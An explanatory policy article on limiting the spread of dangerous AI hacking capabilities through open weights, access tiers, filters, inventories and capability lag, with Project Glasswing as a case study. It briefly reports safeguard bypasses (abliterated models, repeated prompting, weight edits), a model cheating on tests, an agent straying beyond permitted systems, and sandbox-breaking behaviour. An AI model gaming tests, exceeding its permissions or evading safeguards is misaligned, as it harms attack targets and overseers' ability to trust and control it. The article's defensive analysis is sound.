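# Stopping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, or removing them where they already exist

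## What counts as restricting spread and what counts as removal

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that would materially help a person, or the model itself, cause severe harm. The usual examples are helping with a biological attack and helping break into computer networks. Developers and governments can try to limit the harm through restriction, which keeps the capability from reaching people and systems that do not have it yet, or through remediation, which removes or disables it where it already exists. The difference matters because a company can decline to hand over a model much more easily than it can get one back.

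### Models, weights and services

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, which store everything the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it.

Most people never handle a model's weights. They use a website or a programming interface (an API) to reach a hosted model, which runs on the provider's computers. Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse, close accounts and shut the service down. These service-level safeguards are separate from the weights, so a copy of the weights does not include them.

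An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models open source, but developers usually publish the weights without the training code or data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared an open-weight model to a helper that "you just get to take home". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers who release weights permanently lose the ability to detect misuse, repair weak safeguards, control who has access or withdraw the model. Users benefit because they can keep their data private and rely on a model that no provider can alter or discontinue.

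Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. Anyone who has the model's weights can fine-tune it as they like. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model while the weights stay with the provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example.

Developers also use further training to teach models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is easy to mistake for a lack of capability. In June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are identical except for Fable's safeguards, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. When those safeguards block a customer's hacking request, the model still has the skill. Refusals that developers train into the model itself can also be easy to get around. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of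 the hacking tasks that AISI set it, but a small number of repeat attempts got past the refusals. CBS News found that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means that somebody has altered them to stop refusing. Many of those may be weak models, but the alteration seems to have become routine.

### The five settings

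A setting is any place where somebody can use a capability. Researchers often arrange access on a scale. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises Solaiman's scale, which runs from a fully closed model through staged release and hosted access to downloadable weights and full openness. Such scales describe what one developer does with its own model, but models trained by others can have the same capability. Including those models, there are five settings: the developer's own laboratory, a group of selected users, a public service, downloadable copies and their modified versions, and independently trained models.

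The ability to find and exploit software flaws passed through all five in 2026. About four months after one company announced it, a weaker form was free to download.

The laboratory in this case is Anthropic, and the model is Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced on April 7. AISI describes its tests of the model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The hardest test the model passed was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI draws conclusions only about small, weakly defended systems where the attacker already has a way in.

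Anthropic gave the model to selected users first. Through the initiative described in *Project Glasswing*, it gave eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access for defensive security work, and extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. According to the company, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

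The public service followed on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The company kept a similar split in September, releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable is hard to classify because the public model has the skill, but the public cannot use it as long as the filters work. The capability has therefore not reached the public setting.

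Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and later published the weights for download, The Decoder reported. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before the weights came out. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Every downloaded copy is a separate setting, and so is every fine-tuned version, because nothing Moonshot does to its original changes them.

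Kimi K3 is also an independently trained model, because Moonshot produced its own weights and did not need Anthropic's. Another is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports that sceptics of Anthropic's claims argue that GPT-5.5 is on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. By the time of the Kimi K3 tests, UK AISI and CAISI had seen four publicly released closed-weight models finish The Last Ones. Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview, but not who used other companies' models. A developer can also gain some of a rival model's skill without its weights by training on its outputs, which is called distillation.

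Whether a setting "has" a capability depends partly on where one sets the bar. Kimi K3 has it if the bar is attacking a small, poorly defended network. UK AISI and CAISI also tested models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, and looked for attacks that let the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 managed none, while the most capable models managed 20 on average. Someone who cares about attacks of that severity would say the capability had not yet reached open weights in July 2026 and would still see a reason to restrict it.

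### Sorting the measures

Restriction limits the spread of a dangerous capability from one setting to another, and remediation removes the capability from a setting where it already exists. The common measures can be classified as follows.

| Setting | Restriction (before the capability arrives) | Remediation (once it is there) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's laboratory | Leaving material on the subject out of the training data | Unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or skills |
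| Selected users | Vetting users; access tiers | Closing accounts |
| Public service | Access tiers; filters in place at launch | Filters added later; withdrawal of the service |
| Downloadable copies | Withholding the weights; protecting them from theft | Very little, since each holder controls a separate copy |
| Independently trained models | Export rules on chips and models; data filtering by the other developer | Only what the other developer chooses to do |

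Engineers tend to sort the same measures differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to misuse, groups them by where they act. Refusal training and unlearning work on the model, monitoring and access limits work on the system around it, and security protects the weights from theft. This grouping helps in deciding which team does the work, but it leaves out timing. A filter restricts spread if it is in place before public release, but if the provider adds it to a service where people have been getting hacking help for months, it removes access they already had.

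Unlearning can count as both remediation and restriction. A developer that removes a skill from its model and then publishes the weights has remediated its own copy and, if the removal lasts, kept the skill from spreading to everyone who downloads the model. That condition may be hard to meet. Shah and colleagues say that complete removal "has so far remained elusive technically" and may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical.

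Repairing the software flaws themselves is adaptation, which reduces the harm a capability does without restricting its spread or removing it.

### Two hard cases

Training a new model without material on hacking counts as restricting spread, because the new model had not already acquired the capability. It removes nothing from the developer's previous model. Moonshot took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, and people who downloaded Kimi K3 still have it. Tencent did much the same with Hy4, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. In Moonshot's own tests, which nobody has independently verified, K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws. The filtering held back some of the increase from one generation to the next.

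The same reasoning applies to hosted models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's cyber capabilities, while keeping access to Mythos Preview limited. The training experiments count as restricting spread to Opus 4.7, and they did not change what Mythos Preview could do. Unlike Moonshot, a hosted provider can also retire the old model on the day it launches the filtered one. Users of the service then lose the capability, but only because the old model was retired.

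The other hard case is a public service that its provider narrows to verified users. Opus 4.7 comes close, since it shipped with automatic blocks on high-risk cyber requests and a Cyber Verification Program, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Because the blocks were in place at launch, no Opus 4.7 user lost anything, and the measure counts as restriction. If Anthropic had added the same blocks three months later, unverified customers would have lost a capability they already had, which is remediation. For people who signed up after the change, the same rule would be restriction, and verified customers would notice no difference.

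The claim that a provider "removed the capability" means little unless the reader knows who lost it. When a provider limits a service to fewer users, the model's weights are unchanged, and the provider could restore access in an afternoon. Former users also keep whatever they obtained while the service was open, such as working attack code.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Nearly every measure in the table also hinders people with good reasons to use the model. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and warn that limits on capabilities can reduce legitimate use more than misuse. In one of their milder examples, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. More recently, Anthropic tuned Fable 5's filters to block too much rather than too little, and acknowledged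 that some harmless queries would go to an older model instead, TechSpot reported.

To judge a measure, Anderljung and Hazell multiply two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm of the misuses with the total benefit of the uses:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The Targetedness Ratio compares what the measure does to each:

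Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The product is the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a result above 1 means the measure does more good than damage. At one point the paper's text inverts the ratio that defines targetedness, but the equation fits the rest of the argument, in which a higher ratio favours the measure.

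Suppose a service receives 1,000 legitimate hacking requests for every malicious one, and a malicious request does 200 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. The Value Ratio is 0.2, meaning that the service does five times as much good as harm. A filter that stops 90% of malicious requests and 3% of legitimate ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 30. The product of the two ratios is 6, so the filter prevents six times as much harm as the good it blocks. If it stopped 30% of legitimate requests instead, the product would fall to 0.6 and the filter would block more good than harm. The product would also fall to 0.6 for the original filter if nine in ten of the attackers it blocks got the same help elsewhere, because it would then prevent only a tenth as much harm. The calculation therefore depends on how many settings already have the capability, even for a provider concerned only with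 its own service.

Anderljung and Hazell expect limits on capabilities to do worse by this measure than later steps, such as containing the damage or punishing the culprit, because a provider that blocks a request knows less than a court that looks back on a crime. They consider such limits justified when the later steps do not work well enough, the potential harm is very large, and there is a way to target the limits at misuse. Limits on hacking are hard to target because a criminal and the person responsible for securing a network may ask the same question about the best ways to break into it. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that providers can do better by looking at a user's behaviour over many requests than by judging each one alone. Providers can do this only while the model stays on their computers.

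## Finding where a capability already exists and how fast it is spreading

The choice between restriction and remediation depends on where the capability already exists, so the first task is an inventory. Each inventory covers one capability at one level of skill. It lists the models that reach that level, who can use each model, what safeguards apply to those users, and what other sources offer the same help.

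Inventories go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 exploited none of the V8 flaws in its July 2026 tests, so anyone taking an inventory that month could reasonably have concluded that no open-weight model could exploit them. In August, Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3.

### An inventory for one capability

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build a complete exploit (working attack code) on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a set of tests on V8 flaws, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they also cite CAISI, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable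 open-weight model.

If the level of concern is a working V8 exploit, part of the inventory for autumn 2026 looks like this:

| Model | Does it reach the level? | Who can use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Yes, in 56 of 410 attempts | Organisations that Anthropic selected | Vetting and control of accounts |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Presumably, since it is Mythos 5 behind filters | The public | Filters on the hosted service |
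| Kimi K3 (July) | No, on 41 flaws | Anyone with the hardware | Did not stop attempted attacks |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Yes, in 50 of 410 attempts | Anyone with the hardware | Simple techniques get past them |

Safeguards need their own tests, because a written refusal policy shows little about how often attackers get through. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks, but the same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models. Kumari reports that the team also altered a copy of GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals, and that the copy still performed most normal tasks.

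Other sources of help include skilled people, ordinary hacking tools and published information. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone could already read the fixes, and the model did the expert work needed to exploit them. It therefore helps to record both what each source provides and what it leaves out.

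### The frontier and a fixed level of capability

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between frontier targets and fixed-capability targets. Tracking a frontier target means following the best current models, whatever they can do, while tracking a fixed-capability target means following everyone who reaches a particular level, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid.

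The best models cost more to build each year, so few organisations can build them and a government can watch those few. But matching a level of capability that somebody else has already reached gets cheaper over time. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

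The two ways of tracking can give different pictures of the same month. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that scores models on a range of tests. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, which matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, while Claude Fable 5 led with 60. Someone tracking which company is ahead would see a nine-point gap, but if the danger starts at a score of 50, the capability was already free to download.

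The risk of misuse depends mostly on what a model can do, rather than how far it trails the best models. If GLM-5.3 can break into a hospital's systems, a better model in a laboratory doesn't protect the hospital unless somebody uses it to fix the hospital's software.

### Why a fixed level gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of the process. It starts with the money a developer invests in compute, the computing power used for training. Hardware prices determine how many calculations the money buys:

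compute budget = f_h(investment)

The quality of the training methods determines how well a model performs after that many calculations:

performance = f_a(compute budget)

Putting the two together gives performance as a function of money:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the same investment buys more performance every year. Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean something measurable, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word. A capability is what the model can do in the world. They assume that a given "Capability X" appears once performance passes a threshold.

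Two effects follow. The access effect is that the investment needed to reach X falls, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. The biggest spenders therefore reach X first and have moved on to newer capabilities by the time smaller developers reach it.

Suppose that training a model with Capability X costs $1 billion today and that the cost halves every six months. A large laboratory can spend $250 million on a model, a smaller company $4 million and a research group $100,000.

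| Year | Cost of X | Who can now afford it | What the laboratory's $250 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Nobody | A quarter of what X needs |
| 1 | $250 million | The laboratory | Exactly what X needs |
| 4 | $3.9 million | The smaller company | 64 times what X needs |
| 7 | $61,000 | The research group | 4,096 times what X needs |

A cost that halves every six months is falling at close to the historical rates that Pilz and colleagues cite. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and better methods halved the compute needed for an image-recognition task every nine months. Together, these halve the cost about every six and a half months. The price of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, which is slightly slower than halving every six months. Costs for a particular dangerous skill could fall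 faster or slower.

Recent models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, although it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

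The basic model assumes that each developer's budget stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Large developers have raised their spending quickly and keep some of their best methods secret, both of which widen their lead. Letting people use models trained by others narrows it. If the smaller company in the example publishes its weights in year 4, the research group gets X more than two years before it could have afforded to train its own model. If the large laboratory publishes its weights, the group gets X in year 1.

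How soon a capability becomes widely available therefore depends less on what an individual can afford than on how soon a developer that has it is willing to publish the weights. An inventory should include developers that are close to reaching the capability and have a record of releasing weights.

Training compute is also a poor guide to what specialised models can do. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. They warn that similar biological tools could help with weapons, and a list of only the models trained with the most compute would miss them.

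### How long the lag is

Capability lag is the time between the first model reaching a given level of capability and the first open-weight model reaching it. To measure it, researchers take an open-weight model, find when the best closed models were at the same level, and count the months between. They have to decide which tests to use and what counts as "the same level".

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. Because index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the recalculations.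 The average lag was four months, and the average gap in scores was 8 points.

The 5% rule makes the lag of open-weight models look shorter. It would have been six months if Epoch had required a strictly higher score. The rule matters for models like Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 in April 2026. That is above GPT-5 from August 2025 and below Gemini 3 Pro from November, at 153.5, but the margins of error for all three overlap.

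Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, so those models may lack the public scores needed for the index.

In July 2026, AISI reported that open-weight models lagged the best models by 4 to 7 months in cyber skills. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

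Both models did worse in long simulated attacks. In The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network from AISI's Mythos Preview tests, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the leading models in cyber capabilities. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. Also, when a model stalls partway, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or cannot carry out a long plan.

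AISI says its cyber results do not support conclusions about other capabilities. A four-month lag in hacking does not mean that open-weight models are four months behind in biology, where the training data and tests are different. The result also cannot be used to predict how quickly open-weight models will match a sudden jump such as Mythos Preview.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. A single benchmark can show a much shorter lag than an index. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only about four months before GLM-5.3 came out.

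| Measure | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| AISI, cyber tests | Open-weight releases of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, overall index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| yaroslavvb, Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
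| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the last two rows don't show that the gap is widening. AISI's two readings are easier to compare, and they show the cyber gap narrowing between 2025 and mid-2026. For planning, four to seven months seems a fair range for hacking, and four months is the cautious choice for anyone who has to prepare defences in that time.

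A downloadable model can still be too large for most people to run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. In the meantime, criminals can rent larger machines. The long simulated attacks cost AISI an estimated $46 per run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5.

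### What one more model adds

A capable new model may add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond existing models and other sources. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk, which can be illustrated with the Firefox experiment.

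1. What is the threat? A criminal turns Mozilla's published fixes into an attack on people who have not received the update.
2. How large is the risk without the model? Skilled attackers could already study published fixes, and the delay before users receive them was a known weakness.
3. What defences already exist? Updates protect users once Mozilla ships them.
4. What evidence shows that the model adds risk? GLM-5.3 did the work for about $1,000 per release. To find the added risk, one also needs to know what a human expert or an earlier model would have cost.
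5. How easily can defenders deal with the added risk? Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.
6. What is uncertain? Nobody knows how many criminals were held back by the cost of expert labour.

The method requires comparing a model with realistic alternatives. Without the second question, almost any useful model looks dangerous. A chatbot that explains how a virus spreads, for example, may only be repeating a textbook. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that the research available at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open-weight models for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, though this does not mean the marginal risk is small.

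A common objection is that small increments add up. If a novice has a 5% chance of carrying out a particular attack, and each of six successive releases raises that chance by 3 percentage points, the chance after the sixth release is 23%, more than four times what it was. Yet every developer can truthfully say that its model added little to the one before. The problem grows if each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, as can happen when release rules compare new models with existing ones.

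Comparing the sixth developer's model with the original 5% baseline overstates what withholding that model can achieve, because the chance would still be 20% without it. The previous model is the right baseline for a developer deciding on a single release, but a government deciding on a rule for all six developers should use the original 5%, because its rule could affect the whole increase. An inventory can record both comparisons.

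### How an inventory goes wrong

An accurate benchmark score can still mislead if the benchmark leaves out skills that a real attack requires. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks to judge Mythos Preview, but most of them measure how well a model builds an exploit, and a real attacker must also find a weakness to exploit. Test scores could be even less informative about real help in biology, where a model that answers written questions well may be of little use to a beginner who cannot carry out the laboratory work.

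Low scores can also understate the danger, because an attacker who can run thousands of cheap attempts may need only one success. In another Anthropic test that Kumari describes, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in only 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In a separate trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of model use.

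Some high scores come from cheating. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Irregular, the model successfully carried out multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated instructions. Testers need to read the record of what a model did before counting a correct answer as evidence of skill.

Tests by companies that sell security products need to be interpreted with particular care. In November 2026 the Israeli firm A Security published a comparison in which two Chinese open-weight models matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The firm built new web applications for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. Each application contained 14 planted flaws and realistic defences. The models ran inside A Security's own system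 of four cooperating agents and worked through the same 100 leads. Each model had three runs.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 13 of the 14 flaws (93%) in every run. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 12 (86%) per run, though only GLM-5.3 found every flaw at least once across its three runs. Each confirmed finding cost $0.81 with DeepSeek, $10.49 with GLM-5.3, and between $9.54 and $31.85 with the closed models.

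A Security said these costs covered only the four agents that carried out the attacks, not finding leads, using a browser or writing reports. It priced GLM-5.3 at official rates and the other models at what it had spent. DeepSeek strayed from its assigned lead more often than the others. That matters little to a criminal, but it could take a defender's agent into systems it has no permission to touch.

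The result is consistent with a lag of several months, because the comparison included none of Anthropic's models and covered only flaws in web applications, which are one part of hacking. It shows that open-weight models can do this job well at a low price, so an inventory of that skill should include them. A much broader test would be needed to show that they have caught up in hacking generally.

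Tests can also miss capabilities. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up to them. Pilz and colleagues warn that some dangerous capabilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available and many more people are trying things with it. A model that fails a test may therefore still have the capability. When the inventory lists a capability as absent, it should give the date and how hard the testers tried, and the model should be retested whenever somebody finds a better way to use it.

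## Limiting who can use a hosted model

If an inventory finds a dangerous capability only in hosted models, the companies that run those models can still decide who uses it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an approach in which the developer keeps the AI system on its own computers and lets people use it without giving them a copy. The developer must restrict what people can do with the system and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse engineering it. Shevlane argues that cloud services suit both tasks better than software that runs on users' own hardware, because users can take that software apart.

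### How providers grade access

A provider can offer one model in several versions with different safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted organisations. It kept that split for version 5.2 in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The two versions differ in their classifiers, which are separate programs that check a request before the model answers it or the answer before the user sees it. Fable's classifiers block exploit writing, penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points), and most biology research. An older Anthropic model then answers instead, Opus 4.8 for hacking and Opus 5 for biology.

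Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the classifiers on Fable 5, the June version, intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocked requests cannot confirm this, because a filter that misses more attacks also blocks fewer requests. Calculating the Targetedness Ratio would require knowing how many of the blocks that no longer occur would have stopped an attacker.

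Users who need more than the public version offers can apply for broader access. On October 6 Anthropic merged its two access schemes for security work into a Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) describe the terms.

| Tier | What it adds | Who can apply | Checks |
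|---|---|---|---|
| None (public models) | Finding and fixing flaws in one's own code | Anyone | None |
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Identity check and a subscription |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems, attack tools, testing of exploits | Organisations only | Company check, phishing-resistant login, controlled credentials |
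| Specialized | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers and the like | A small group of organisations | Joint vetting with the US government |

Each customer is approved only for particular uses. A security team in the Defense tier can use the model to reverse-engineer malware, but it needs Red Team access to use the model to attack its own network. Approval also covers only the customer. OpenAI's terms for an earlier scheme barred approved customers from extending their access to outside users or building it into products for their own customers.

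Monitoring and bans come after approval. Anthropic looks for patterns of misuse across many requests, so by default it keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days. Some business customers have agreements that Anthropic will keep none of their data. For them, the company is testing a system that automatically runs the same monitoring on records in the customer's own storage, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

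A provider can also give users the results of a capability without giving them the model. Since August, customers of the scanning product Claude Security have been able to run Mythos on code they own and get back a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They cannot send the model their own requests, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model. However, somebody must build a separate product for each approved task.

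### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, the roughly 50 organisations in Project Glasswing could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic covered up to $100 million of their usage, after which it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the chunks of text that providers count to measure use). It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

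In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare, after each had met its security requirements. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose them because it estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA had also joined. Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview in the programme that month, but a US government order soon interrupted access (Fortune, 2026). In October the Glasswing members moved into the Specialized tier, and in November vetted organisations got Mythos 5.2 at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the original price.

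Counts of what they found and repaired vary widely.

| Count | Found | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scan, to May 22 | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 |
| Partner survey and open-source scan, to October | About 135,000 flaws, more than 33,000 of them serious | Over 9,300 patches |
| Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws, to November 2 | 37,966 possible flaws | 217 |

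Partners who own their code can repair it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its main systems and rated 400 serious. The 135,000 total comes mostly from a survey of 33 organisations, and Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher. Dividing patches by flaws gives a repair rate of about 7%, though one patch can fix several.

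Open-source software has been much slower to repair. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and by May had identified 6,202 possible flaws that the model rated as serious. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's own staff, checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes.

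By November the backlog had grown. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, reports that Anthropic had added 11,813 possible flaws to its ledger since September but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck calls the total of 217 fixes a "staggering failure". Comparing that total with all 37,966 possible flaws is too harsh, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that maintainers had received 5,083 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, and had fixed 217 of them, or about 4%. The ledger probably misses some fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic. Even if maintainers have fixed all 442, the share is below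 9%.

Checking the reports takes much of the effort. Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand, and it began letting maintainers order scans and sort through the results themselves. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of the reports he received, rejecting 19 and confirming six as low severity.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the number would also be low if defenders fixed flaws before attackers found them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. In June the company could point to the industry's custom of keeping a new flaw secret for up to 90 days. The custom explained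 less in November, when four-fifths of the findings were still not public.

Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, but they spent more of it finding flaws than fixing them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparably capable models within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. Owners of unpatched software now have to assume that attackers can search it for flaws with a similar model.

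### GPT-6 Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI faced the same decision in September with GPT-6 Astra. The company rated the model "Critical" for hacking, and the model can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. OpenAI gave a small group of "alpha testers" access to the model's full hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The company said it would watch how the model performed with these testers before widening access.

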